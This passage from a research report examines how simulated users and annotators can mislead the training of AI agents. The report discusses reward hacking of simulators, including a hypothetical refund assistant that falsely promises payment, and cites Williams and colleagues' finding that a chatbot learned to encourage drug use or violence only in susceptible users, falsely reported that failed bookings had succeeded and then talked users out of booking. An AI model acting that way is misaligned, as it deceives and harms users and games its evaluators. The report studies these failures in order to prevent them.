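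One copy of an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with MIMESIS playing the user, and another trained with GPT-5.5 in that role. Nine other simulators then played the user in tests covering eight kinds of task, three of which were new to both agents. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged a higher score with each of the nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and its overall average was 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other.

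All nine tests compared the same two trained agents, so nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one agent had simply come out of training better at the tasks, it would probably have won with most of the simulators, whatever it had learned about users. Five of the nine simulators were general-purpose models playing a user, the kind that Phan and colleagues criticize. They report that an agent's success rate is 19 to 21 percentage points higher when leading models play the τ-bench customer than when people do.

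They report no test of the trained agents on people, which matters because other evidence about MIMESIS is mixed. It had the lowest overall score of six simulators in the three-level comparison by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, described in the previous section. Both results could be right, since a simulator might imitate particular users poorly and still give an agent useful practice.

### When part of the message is missing

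Making simulated users less cooperative might make them more realistic. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Not Every User Says It All*, using retail tasks from τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, where an agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. Their simulated customer stated everything clearly, but a program replaced some of the customer's sentences with the word "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The customer didn't know which sentences were lost.

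These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent when every sentence arrived and when each had a 40 percent chance of being lost:

| Training | τ²-bench, nothing lost | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, nothing lost | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Nothing lost | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

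Training on incomplete messages did not make the agent better at handling them. On τ²-bench, its performance dropped less when sentences were missing, but only because it did worse on complete messages. Mixing customers who send complete messages with customers who send incomplete ones, or gradually raising the share of missing sentences, did not clearly help either.

Warning the agent in its prompt that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often on ToolWOZ but had almost no effect on success, so its difficulty was not a reluctance to ask. Bao and colleagues restarted 150 conversations from a point where a sentence had gone missing. Restoring the sentence raised the average reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered about two fifths of that gain, or a quarter in the 105 conversations where a later check confirmed that a booking detail was missing. Asking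 after every lost sentence recovered only an eighth, so the agent needed to know which gaps mattered.

Standard training is bad at teaching this because all the messages in a conversation share one advantage, so a well-timed question gets no more credit than the failed search before it. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep a hidden note of what the task required, what was missing and what it had tried. The training procedure could then find moments in different conversations where the agent was in the same situation and compare what it did next. With 40 percent of sentences lost in both training and testing, this method raised success on ToolWOZ from 74.8 to 81.5 percent for the larger agent and from 72.0 to 76.8 percent for a smaller one. The gains on τ²-bench were less consistent.

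The lost sentences were marked "inaudible", so the agent could tell that something was missing, as it could on a bad phone line. A reticent customer who never mentions her order number leaves no such sign. Real customers may also know less than the simulated ones did, or change their minds. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how well either training method prepares an agent for customers who hold things back.

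Training with customers whose every sentence arrived had the side effect of making the agent more likely to act without confirmation, which would worry a shop. When a customer's "yes" was lost, the untrained agent usually asked again and went ahead without an answer only 18 percent of the time. The trained agent went ahead 78 percent of the time. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, so it never penalized skipping the confirmation.

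### Judging a simulator by the assistants it trains

Suh and colleagues propose defining a user simulator's quality the way their experiment measures it, by how well assistants trained with the simulator perform with real people. One precedent is *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019), which compared six simulators partly by having people talk to the systems trained with them.

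The definition fits Sargent's view that validity depends on purpose. It also removes the need to decide which resemblances matter. The simulated users in the previous section who approved broken work scored high on several measures, but an assistant trained to please them would probably hand in broken work, and real people would object.

A good result with real users doesn't show that the simulated users are realistic, though. Engineers sometimes train robots in simulations where friction varies at random, far more than in any real room, because a robot that copes with the whole range will probably cope with real friction. A deliberately erratic simulated customer might be good practice in the same way, but the shop still couldn't use that customer to estimate how many real refunds its assistant will get right.

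The result depends on the judges, the starting model and the training method as well as the simulator. With standard training, Bao and colleagues' garbled customers were no better for practice than clear ones. With their own method, the smaller agent scored about 4 percentage points higher with garbled customers after practicing with them than after practicing with clear ones (76.8 versus 72.9 percent), but the larger agent gained less than a point.

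Training results also vary by chance. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator and starting model, so the intervals in their human study cover differences between participants but not between training runs. In one of Bao and colleagues' experiments, three runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 percentage points. Suh and colleagues' benchmark comparison is somewhat more reliable because they repeated it with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and got the same order for all four main simulators.

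Both assistants were small, and only the 3-billion-parameter one was tested with real people. A much stronger assistant may already handle vague requests well and have less to gain. Its replies would also differ from those of the 2023 and 2024 models that WildChat users talked to, so the fine-tuned simulator would have to extrapolate how people react to its replies. An assistant's replies can also move away from those models' replies during training, and the assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

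Each training run took about three days on eight high-end processors, or about 600 processor-hours, and the study's 16 runs took about 10,000 processor-hours in total. Paying the 283 participants $10 each cost $2,830. A team that has already paid for the training therefore has little reason to skip testing with real people.

The larger drawback is that developers get the result only after training, and it doesn't show them what to fix. A developer who learns that people see no improvement can't tell whether the simulated users were too polite, too patient or too slow to leave. Suh and colleagues looked for easier checks by comparing nine measures of how closely simulators resemble real users with the benchmark results. Simulators that matched real users' message lengths, meaning and stopping points tended to produce better assistants, while matching their word lengths or capitalization made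 no difference. But with nine measures and only eight simulators, some measures would correlate with the results by chance, and any measure that separates the fine-tuned simulators from the role-playing ones will look useful. A fairer test would be to choose the measures first and then use them to predict how well an assistant trained with a new simulator will do with people.

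## Policies that exploit flaws in simulated people

Training with poor simulated users can be a waste of time, as it was for the assistant that real people liked no better than the untrained one. It can also make an assistant worse. Because training rewards only an assistant's score in the simulator, it tends to strengthen any behavior that raises that score, even if the behavior drives real customers away. The hypothetical refund assistant that learned to ask ten questions is an extreme case.

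### How a search for high scores finds errors

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write the sim-to-real gap as the simulated score minus the real one, which means that

simulated score = real score + error,

where the error is different for each policy. A policy can reach a high simulated score by serving people well or by having a large error in its favor. Training uses only the sum, so a search for high scores is also a search for favorable errors.

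Suppose a shop tries out 1,000 assistants, each of which would score exactly 60 out of 100 with real customers. The simulator's errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winning assistant scores about 60 + 3.24 × 5 = 76. With people it still scores 60. The more assistants the shop tries, the larger the illusion becomes:

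| Assistants tried | Best simulated score | Real score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68 | 60 |
| 100 | 73 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 60 |

Testing the winner on a new batch of conversations in the same simulator would also give about 76, because the extra 16 points come from a fixed error in how the simulator models customers' reactions to this assistant, not from luck.

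Assistants usually differ in real quality too. If their real scores also have a standard deviation of 5, their simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, and the winner scores about 83 in simulation. On average, half of its lead over the others is real, so it would score about 71 with real people. Training has helped in this case, but the simulator shows twice the true improvement.

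In both versions of the example, searching longer never makes the winner worse with people. Searching longer does make it worse when the behavior with the largest favorable error is also bad for real customers. Suppose the shop's assistant is worth 68 with people halfway through training and scores 72 in the simulator. It then starts promising customers that their money is on its way, but does nothing to send it. Simulated customers believe any such promise, so this behavior scores 85 in the simulator, and training will favor it even though it is worth only 40 with people.

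Real training changes one assistant in small steps instead of drawing a thousand unrelated ones, and successive versions share most of their errors. So the numbers above illustrate the mechanism but are not an estimate of the gap's size in practice.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

If the shop compared simulated and real scores for 20 of the 1,000 assistants, chosen at random, it would probably find an average error within two points of zero. The simulated score for a typical assistant would be off by about four points. Both findings would be correct, and the simulator might well pass validation, but the shop could not infer from them that the score of the assistant it will select is off by 16 points.

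The same problem arises within a conversation. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) observe in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. Suppose a simulated customer reacts realistically to 99 of every 100 messages from the current assistant, and unrealistically only when it promises that her money is on its way. The current assistant rarely makes that promise, but a trained assistant may make it in every conversation. The simulator would then be wrong in every conversation, even though it hasn't changed.

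A study of robots shows that a simulator can become more accurate but less useful for training policies. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that a control policy can learn to walk without the robot. Singh gave 18 copies of this simulator a little more training on new data. All 18 then predicted recorded motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk in a separate physics model. In a pilot, policies from three simulators that Singh had rebuilt fell in every attempt, while a policy from the original simulator fell in 10 percent. The policies that always fell had earned higher rewards in simulation.

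One reason was that the 10,000 recorded moments of walking did not include a single fall, so the rebuilt simulators almost never predicted one. A collection of successful refund conversations would have the same gap, because it contains no customer who loses patience and leaves. Singh's best check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each simulator and see whether it still walked. A shop could do the same with its current assistant, though this would test the simulated customers only in conversations like the ones that assistant produces. Singh's evidence comes from one robot design, with no tests on hardware, and all 18 copies derive from one simulator.

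### An agent that got better and worse at once

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the Chinese company Baidu, is the clearest report of this pattern with simulated customers. The team generated more than 20,000 practice tasks for customer service agents in fields such as travel, retail and healthcare. As in τ-bench, the reward depends on the state of a database and not on the customer's opinion, so an agent can't raise it through flattery. The agent could still learn to phrase questions in ways that get unusually helpful answers from the particular model playing the customer.

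To test for this, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter agent with two versions of the same simulated customer, played by the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The versions differed only in temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. If the model gives "sure" a probability of 60 percent and "okay" 40 percent, it chooses them at those rates at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.1, it chooses "sure" about 98 percent of the time. The low-temperature customer therefore gives nearly the same reply each time the agent says the same thing.

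| | Trained with temperature 0.1 | Trained with temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| τ²-bench score with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer | Stayed high | Stable |
| τ²-bench score with GPT-4.1 as the customer | Retail score peaked around steps 600 to 700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, and higher in the end |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would have chosen the agent trained with the predictable customer and kept training it. But when a different model played the customer, that agent lost ability it had already gained. The lack of practice that comes from predictable users doesn't fully explain this decline, since it would only have stopped the agent from improving.

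Zeng and colleagues describe the decline as sharp but give no scores in their discussion, so its importance is hard to judge. They appear to have trained one agent at each temperature, although identical training runs can differ by several points. They also infer exploitation from the curves, without showing any conversations in which the agent takes advantage of the customer's habits. The higher training reward is ambiguous by itself, because a customer with little randomness may follow the agent's instructions more reliably and so be easier to serve.

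No people took part in this test either. The agent's success fell with GPT-4.1, another simulated customer with its own patterns of behavior. A decline with an unfamiliar simulator is good evidence that the agent has specialized, but its success with real customers might have fallen more, less or not at all.

The experiment also bears on the main result of *LOGIGEN*. The 32-billion-parameter agent succeeds in 79.5 percent of τ²-bench tasks, up from 40.7 percent for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both tests, as it had in training. Zeng and colleagues trained this agent at the safer temperature of 1.0, so a collapse is unlikely. However, several of the other agents in their comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Testing the *LOGIGEN* agent with GPT-4.1 would show how much of its improvement depends on having the same customer model in training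 and testing.

### Booking flights in 2005

Researchers had described the problem two decades earlier, when dialogue systems were simple enough for them to see exactly what went wrong. For *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues built three simulated callers from 697 recorded conversations between people and four telephone booking systems. They used reinforcement learning to train a booking system with each caller. Each system had to find out and confirm a flight's origin, destination, date and time.

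The crudest simulator, the Bigram model, chose the caller's reply based only on what the system had just said. The most sophisticated one, the Pietquin model, also gave the caller a goal and a memory. The system earned 25 points for each fact it learned and 25 more for each it confirmed, and lost one point for every turn it took.

The system trained with the Bigram caller averaged 129.9 points when tested with the same caller, which was how researchers normally evaluated such systems at the time. This made it look 20 percent better than the best of the four original hand-designed systems, which had averaged 108.2 in its recorded conversations. The trained system averaged only 62.9 when tested with the Pietquin caller.

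Schatzmann and colleagues traced the failure to one behavior. In many situations, the trained system mentioned a fact in passing, as in "flying to London", without asking a question. The Bigram caller usually answered, because people in the recordings had replied to turns containing such mentions. It couldn't represent that they had been replying to a question in the same turn. The Pietquin caller mostly stayed silent when the fact was right, so the system repeated itself and lost a point each time.

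Systems trained with the better callers, by contrast, also did well with the Bigram caller, where all three systems scored about the same. Testing with a better simulator can therefore separate good systems from bad ones when testing with a crude simulator can't.

But all three trained systems opened by asking for all four facts at once. On average they requested more than 90 percent of the missing facts in each situation, compared with 24 to 43 percent for the hand-designed systems. Real callers are likely to misunderstand so many questions at once or hang up, and speech recognition would be less accurate. Swapping simulators could not reveal this problem because all the simulated callers tolerated it. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that this excessive cooperativeness explained part of the good scores.

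Trials with real callers are expensive, so they instead checked whether recorded conversations went better when the original system happened to act like the trained one. The correlation was 0.28 for the system trained on the Pietquin simulator, 0.21 for the one trained on Levin (the third simulator) and 0.16 for the one trained on Bigram, which is a plausible order. But the method is weakest where exploitation is most likely, because the original system hardly ever acted like one that asks four questions at once.

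Researchers have not consistently followed their warning against training and testing with the same simulator. Phan and colleagues tested their agents with nine simulators not used in training. Zeng and colleagues used a second simulator to expose the problem, but not for their main result.

### Shoppers who could really buy something

The Chinese shopping site Taobao could test its policies on the public, which Schatzmann and colleagues would have preferred to do. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a search engine on simulated shoppers. (This Shi is not the one who compared six simulators in 2019.) They first showed some real shoppers results in a randomly varied order and collected about 400 million records. They used these records to train simulated shoppers, each of whom looks at a page of results and then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. They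 also trained a second neural network to distinguish simulated from real behavior, and trained the simulated shoppers to fool it.

Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was most accurate for search policies close to the recorded one. These policies are also the least useful, because they can improve on the recorded policy only slightly. Without constraints, a strong training method found policies that did well with simulated shoppers but poorly with real ones.

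Their remedy was to make unusual actions less rewarding. The engine's action is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products, and most recorded actions were small in overall size. They replaced the reward *r* for an action *a* with

*r*′ = *r* ÷ (1 + max(‖*a*‖ − 0.01, 0)),

where ‖*a*‖ is the action's size. An action of size 0.01 or less keeps its full reward, and one of size 1.01 gets half. An engine can thus still choose an unusual ranking, but only if the simulator predicts far more purchases. Size is an imperfect stand-in for familiarity, because a small action can also be unlike anything in the records. Shi and colleagues used it because the rules behind recorded behavior are usually unavailable, which prevents a direct comparison.

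In live tests, the engine trained with this penalty always sold more than the one trained without it. It also beat two simpler methods that learned directly from the records, with purchases on 10.1 percent of result pages compared with 9.6 and 9.8 percent. Shi and colleagues do not report margins of error for these rates. Reliably distinguishing 10.1 from 9.8 percent takes roughly 160,000 pages per method, a very small number for Taobao, though a large one for a research lab.

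The simulated shoppers also went out of date. The team trained a policy on shoppers built from one day's records and tested it on shoppers built from records a day, a week and a month later. The policy's advantage over random ranking shrank with time. With shoppers that simply imitated recorded choices, the policy did worse than random ranking after a month.

A later paper, *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), criticizes Virtual Taobao because the engine's choices don't affect what a simulated shopper does in the next round, and because the engine recommends a list of numbers instead of actual products. The first flaw means that training can't account for sales lost tomorrow because of an irritating page today. The live tests partly address this flaw, since real shoppers do remember, but they capture only effects that appear during the test.

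### When the simulated user is right to be fooled

In the cases so far, a policy scored well because simulated people differed from real ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied behavior that might also work on real people. They asked what happens if a developer trains a chatbot to get a thumbs-up from its users. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and another language model supplied their feedback. The conversations with especially good or bad feedback became training examples of what to do and what to avoid.

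The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a tool for booking tickets failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded. The Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

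Because not everyone rewards a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, Williams and colleagues also divided the simulated users in the therapy conversations into two groups. Susceptible users, whose descriptions implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement, while independent users did not. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and give harmful advice only to them. The result didn't depend on the exact cues and held even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

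A simulator can meet the definition of validity from the beginning of the report and still train an assistant to mistreat some customers. The refund shop could tolerate an error of three percentage points. Suppose its simulator is completely wrong about 2 percent of customers and perfect for the rest. The simulated success rate of any assistant is then off by at most two points, so the simulator is valid for every policy that training could reach. Yet an assistant trained with it may treat those 2 percent as badly as the simulator allows, since doing so raises its score with them and doesn't lower it with anyone else. A shop that wants to prevent this has to set a separate tolerance for vulnerable customers.

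Mixing ordinary safety training into every round, even as three quarters of the data, did not reduce the harmful behavior much. But it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice. Even without this training, those tests had barely detected the harmful chatbots, especially the ones that targeted a small minority.

Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot then stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned another way to get good feedback after a booking failed. It began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

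Some of this is simulator exploitation as defined earlier. The false booking earned approval because the conversation ended after two exchanges, before the user could discover that there was no ticket. More realistic simulation would help here, because a simulated user who came back the next day would have complained, as a real one would.

Validating simulated users might not help at all with users who want encouragement. If some real people do approve of a chatbot that supports their addiction, then a simulated user who approves is accurate, and the mistake is treating approval as the goal. Williams and colleagues concede that in some settings their simulated feedback doesn't represent most users, but argue that it only has to be plausible for a few. They did no experiments with real users, partly for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how large the real minority is or how easily a chatbot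 could identify it. They cite a user study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

Developers have since mainly blamed the problem on unrealistic simulators. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that agents can exploit simulated users who agree with their mistakes, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. This removes agreement that real users wouldn't give. But real users also agree with some mistakes, and the training leaves that agreement in place and may even reinforce it.

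### More simulators

Zeng and colleagues regard variety as the main protection and call their higher temperature an initial step. A higher temperature varies the customer's wording and probably some of its choices, but a customer that is always polite at a temperature of 0.1 will mostly be polite at 1.0. Zeng and colleagues also suggest adding different language models, personalities and customers who interrupt. Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomization, the robotics practice of randomly varying friction and other features of a simulation. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that simulated users for training now range from cooperative to vague, emotional and personality-driven. It adds that developers have introduced special reward models to capture these behaviors, and each of these models is another imperfect score that training can exploit.

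Using several simulators helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the example with 1,000 equal assistants, suppose the shop averages the scores from four simulators. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 5 to 2.5, and the winner scores 68 instead of 76. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls only to 4.6, and the winner still scores 75.

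Language models that play customers seem to share mistakes. In the τ-bench comparison by Phan and colleagues, the three leading models made an agent look about 20 points too successful, and their results were within two points of one another. The human success rate in that comparison is identical to one that another team had measured with an older agent, so some of the gap may come from a difference between agents. Even so, the three simulators' close agreement doesn't mean they were right. Two smaller models that weren't specially trained to act as users erred in the opposite direction, by 15 and 16 points. Mixing them in would bring the average closer to the human rate without making the simulated customers more realistic.

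A held-out simulator, one that plays no part in training, has the same limitation. If its errors are independent of the training simulator's, the assistant that scored 76 will score about 60 with it, and the shop will notice the drop. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the assistant will score about 73, which will seem to confirm the original score. The three simulated callers from 2005 show both outcomes. The Pietquin caller exposed the pointless confirmations, which were specific to the Bigram caller, but none of the three exposed the problem with asking four questions at once.

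A held-out simulator also loses its independence if developers keep consulting it. Based on Zeng and colleagues' results, a developer might reasonably stop training at step 650, where the score with GPT-4.1 is highest. But that score would then be slightly too high, because the developer used it to choose when to stop. An unbiased estimate requires testing with another simulator or with people.

### Limits on the policy

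Keeping the policy close to familiar behavior addresses the cause more directly, since simulators tend to be most accurate there. The live tests at Taobao are the best evidence for this approach. Language model developers often do something similar by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point. Zeng and colleagues' training method includes such a penalty, but they set its strength to zero in their main training setup. If they did the same in the temperature experiment, nothing held the agent near its starting point, and a test with the penalty on would show whether it prevents the decline.

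Such limits also reduce real improvement. In the version of the example where assistants differ in quality, choosing among 10 instead of 1,000 reduces the simulator's exaggeration from about 11 points to 5, but the winner scores only 65 with people instead of 71. The limits are worthwhile only if the simulator becomes much less accurate as behavior gets less familiar.

A penalty on the average change can also miss changes that affect only a small group of users. The chatbot that manipulated 2 percent of its users behaved normally with the other 98 percent, so its behavior changed very little on average across all conversations.

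### Looking for the worst errors on purpose

Dann and colleagues would instead build the simulator with exploitation in mind. They describe a game in which one player chooses a policy that makes the simulated and real scores differ as much as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to make that difference small. The aim is the simulator with the smallest value of

max over all policies π of |real score of π − simulated score of π|.

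This is close to Sargent's condition that a simulator be accurate over its whole domain, if the domain includes every policy that training might reach. It also permits harmless inaccuracies. For example, a simulated customer may use the wrong punctuation if punctuation never affects any policy's score.

Nobody can try every policy, so Dann and colleagues prove a bound that relies on data. Roughly, the worst gap is no larger than the simulator's average error on the data, multiplied by a factor for how serious errors are and by a coverage factor κ. κ is the largest ratio between how often any policy could produce a situation and how often that situation occurs in the data. If the promise of a refund appears in 1 percent of recorded messages, but an assistant could learn to make it in 30 percent, κ is at least 30. If the promise never appears in the records, κ is infinite and the bound gives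 no guarantee.

One way to improve coverage is to train a policy whose reward is the simulator's error, run it in the real environment, add the results to the data and repeat. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible real performance.

Those tasks involved no people, who would make each step harder. A physical system can be put in the same state many times, but a customer who has heard a false promise can't be returned to the state they were in before hearing it. The error-seeking policy would also need people to talk to, and a shop could hardly let an assistant seek out its customers' least predictable behavior. Paid participants who know what to expect might talk to it instead, but this has the same drawbacks as using people who act as customers. The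 method also doesn't protect against feedback that is accurate but a bad goal.

### Returning to people during training

Only tests with people can detect a mistake that all the simulators share. A single test at the end of training shows whether the finished assistant is good, but exploitation can begin partway through, as it apparently did after step 600 or 700 in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Developers who test several saved versions with people can return to one from before the decline.

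Detecting a large decline takes a manageable number of conversations. If about 60 percent of conversations succeed, reliably detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes around 380 conversations with each version. Five checks would take 1,900. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues' main training run used 512,000 simulated conversations (1,000 steps of 512 each). Halving the size of the decline quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it.

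Developers can save some of this effort by using simulators to decide when to test with people. If an assistant's reward keeps rising while its score with a held-out simulator falls, they have good reason to stop training and test it with people. If that score doesn't fall, this is weaker evidence that the assistant can go untested, because simulators have so much in common. Developers can also add the new human conversations to the simulator's training data, which improves its coverage of the kinds of conversation the assistant now produces. Participants whose conversations shaped the simulator shouldn't also do the final evaluation of the assistant.

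A human check can still miss the behavior that Williams and colleagues found. Among 380 ordinary participants, only about eight would belong to a 2 percent minority, and those eight might rate the assistant highly. Developers would have to deliberately recruit vulnerable users, with appropriate ethical care, or have other people read conversations with such users. They would also have to record outcomes as well as ratings, because a participant who believes she has a ticket will rate the assistant highly even if the airline has no record of it.

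## Simulated annotators

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer or conversation the assistant produces, and a single training run can produce hundreds of thousands. No developer can pay people to rate them all, so developers train a second model to predict people's ratings or have a language model do the rating, and they often combine the two.

### From ratings to a reward

A reward model is a program that gives each answer a score. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same instruction and record which they prefer. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers, the reward model predicts

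probability that a person prefers A to B = e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(B)</sup>).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without asking anyone.

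A simulated annotator is a language model that replaces the people who choose between answers. The developer gives it the instruction, the two answers and some guidelines, and it picks one. In more recent work, a language model often scores the assistant's answers directly, without a reward model in between, and developers call it a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so an assistant can score higher just by exploiting the judge's bias. With a reward model, the score can likewise keep rising after people stop finding the answers any better, which researchers call over-optimization.

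### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and unusually thorough attempt to validate simulated annotators. The team mainly wanted to find out cheaply which training methods work, rather than to train a good assistant on simulated ratings. Developers could then use the best methods with human ratings.

The team first trained LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on 10,000 example answers. The model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and 16 crowdworkers chose between them for about $3,000 in total. The simulated annotators made such choices for $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of what the crowdworkers cost.

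AlpacaFarm built 13 simulated annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, using different prompts. Two were told to favor long or short answers. When AlpacaFarm used the annotators' choices for training, it also reversed a random 25 percent of them to imitate human inconsistency.

Before these reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, nearly matching the 66 percent for a person outside the three. But the crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62 percent of the time, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would have come within a few points of the 13 prompted language models. Dubois and colleagues also dropped a crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which may have raised the agreement slightly.

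They also checked whether simulated ratings lead to the same conclusions about training methods as human ratings. They used several methods to train models on simulated choices, then had simulated annotators compare the models' answers with those of a reference model. They repeated the process with people making the choices and comparing the answers. Across all the models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

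That figure includes models the team had not trained, such as GPT-4 at the top and the original LLaMA at the bottom, which almost any annotator would rank correctly. Among the six models the team had trained, the correlation was 0.94, meaning two neighboring models had swapped places. Six models is a small sample, but comparing rankings is a much better check than measuring agreement on single answers because it tests what the team built the simulator to do.

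Dubois and colleagues also found that simulated annotators favor answers from the model they are built on, a bias that the ranking doesn't show. Simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to the reference model's 61 percent of the time, while people preferred them 53 percent of the time. For GPT-4's answers, the figures were 79 and 70 percent. The bias may explain part of both differences.

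### A more accurate annotator and a wrong conclusion

With human ratings, the assistant's win rate rose and then fell as training pushed the reward model's score higher, peaking after 40 to 80 of a planned 390 steps. The 13 simulated annotators with reversed choices reproduced this rise and fall. With an annotator that used a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising.

A developer who validated simulated annotators only by their agreement with people would have picked the single prompt, because it agreed with people at least as well as the group of 13 did. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68 percent agreement. The developer might then have trained for all 390 steps, which is five to ten times too long for an assistant trained on human ratings.

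| | One GPT-4 prompt | 13 annotators | 13 annotators, 25% reversed | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human majority | 65% or more | 65% | about 57.5% | 66% |
| Choices that differ from the majority of three others from the same source | 10% | 26% | 43% | 35% |
| Win rate falls with more optimization | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Win rate with people after training on these choices | 50% | – | 43% | 55% |

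The 57.5 percent follows from the reversals (0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 35). The simulated annotators that agreed least with people were thus the only ones whose results correctly indicated a problem with training.

Agreement with the majority can't reveal this difference because it measures how often an annotator picks the popular answer, and is a poor measure of how consistently it chooses. Consistency matters because the reward model has to learn from a limited number of choices. Suppose annotators prefer one kind of answer 80 percent of the time. Reversing a random quarter of their choices lowers the figure to 65 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20). They still prefer the same kind of answer, but the distance from 50 percent has halved, so the reward model needs at least four times as many examples to learn the preference equally well. With the same 10,000 choices it makes more mistakes, which training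 can then exploit. A very consistent annotator produces an unusually good reward model, which stays reliable for longer during training than one trained on human choices.

The match with people is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dubois and colleagues calibrated the simulator to produce that match. They tried reversing 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of choices and kept the smallest share that led to a decline.

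Their numbers also suggest that inconsistency isn't the whole explanation. Reversing about 13 percent of choices would have made the simulated annotators as inconsistent as people, based on interpolation between the second and third columns of the table, yet no decline appeared even when 17.5 percent were reversed. People's choices may also be harder for a reward model to learn for another reason, such as that they depend on details of an answer that language models ignore.

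The last row of the table shows that the choice of simulated annotators depends on their purpose. The inconsistent annotators were better for predicting how training on human ratings will go, but worse for producing an assistant that people like. When people judged, the assistant trained on the inconsistent annotators' ratings won 43 percent of comparisons with the reference model, about the same as before this training (44 percent). When the simulated annotators judged, the same kind of training had raised the win rate from 37 to 47 percent. Training on ratings from the single prompt raised the win rate with human judges to 50 percent, and training on human ratings raised it further.

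### The alternative annotator test

AlpacaFarm's comparison with models trained on human feedback is expensive, and many developers only want to know whether a model can replace human raters on a task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that checks whether the model represents a group of human raters at least as well as one of its members does. The procedure needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 rated items.

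Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each mark the same 100 answers from the refund assistant as acceptable or unacceptable, and a language model marks them too. The shop first leaves out Ana. For each answer, it counts how many of the other two gave the same label as Ana and how many gave the same label as the model. Whichever matches more of them is closer. If Ben and Chloe disagree, Ana and the model each match one of them and tie. The shop then does the same for Ben and Chloe:

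| Person left out | Model closer | Tie | Person closer | Model at least as close | Person at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 74 | 12 | 88% | 86% |
| Ben | 22 | 66 | 12 | 88% | 78% |
| Chloe | 4 | 84 | 12 | 88% | 96% |

With two labels, a person can be closer than the model only when all three people agree and the model disagrees with them, so the 12 appears in every row.

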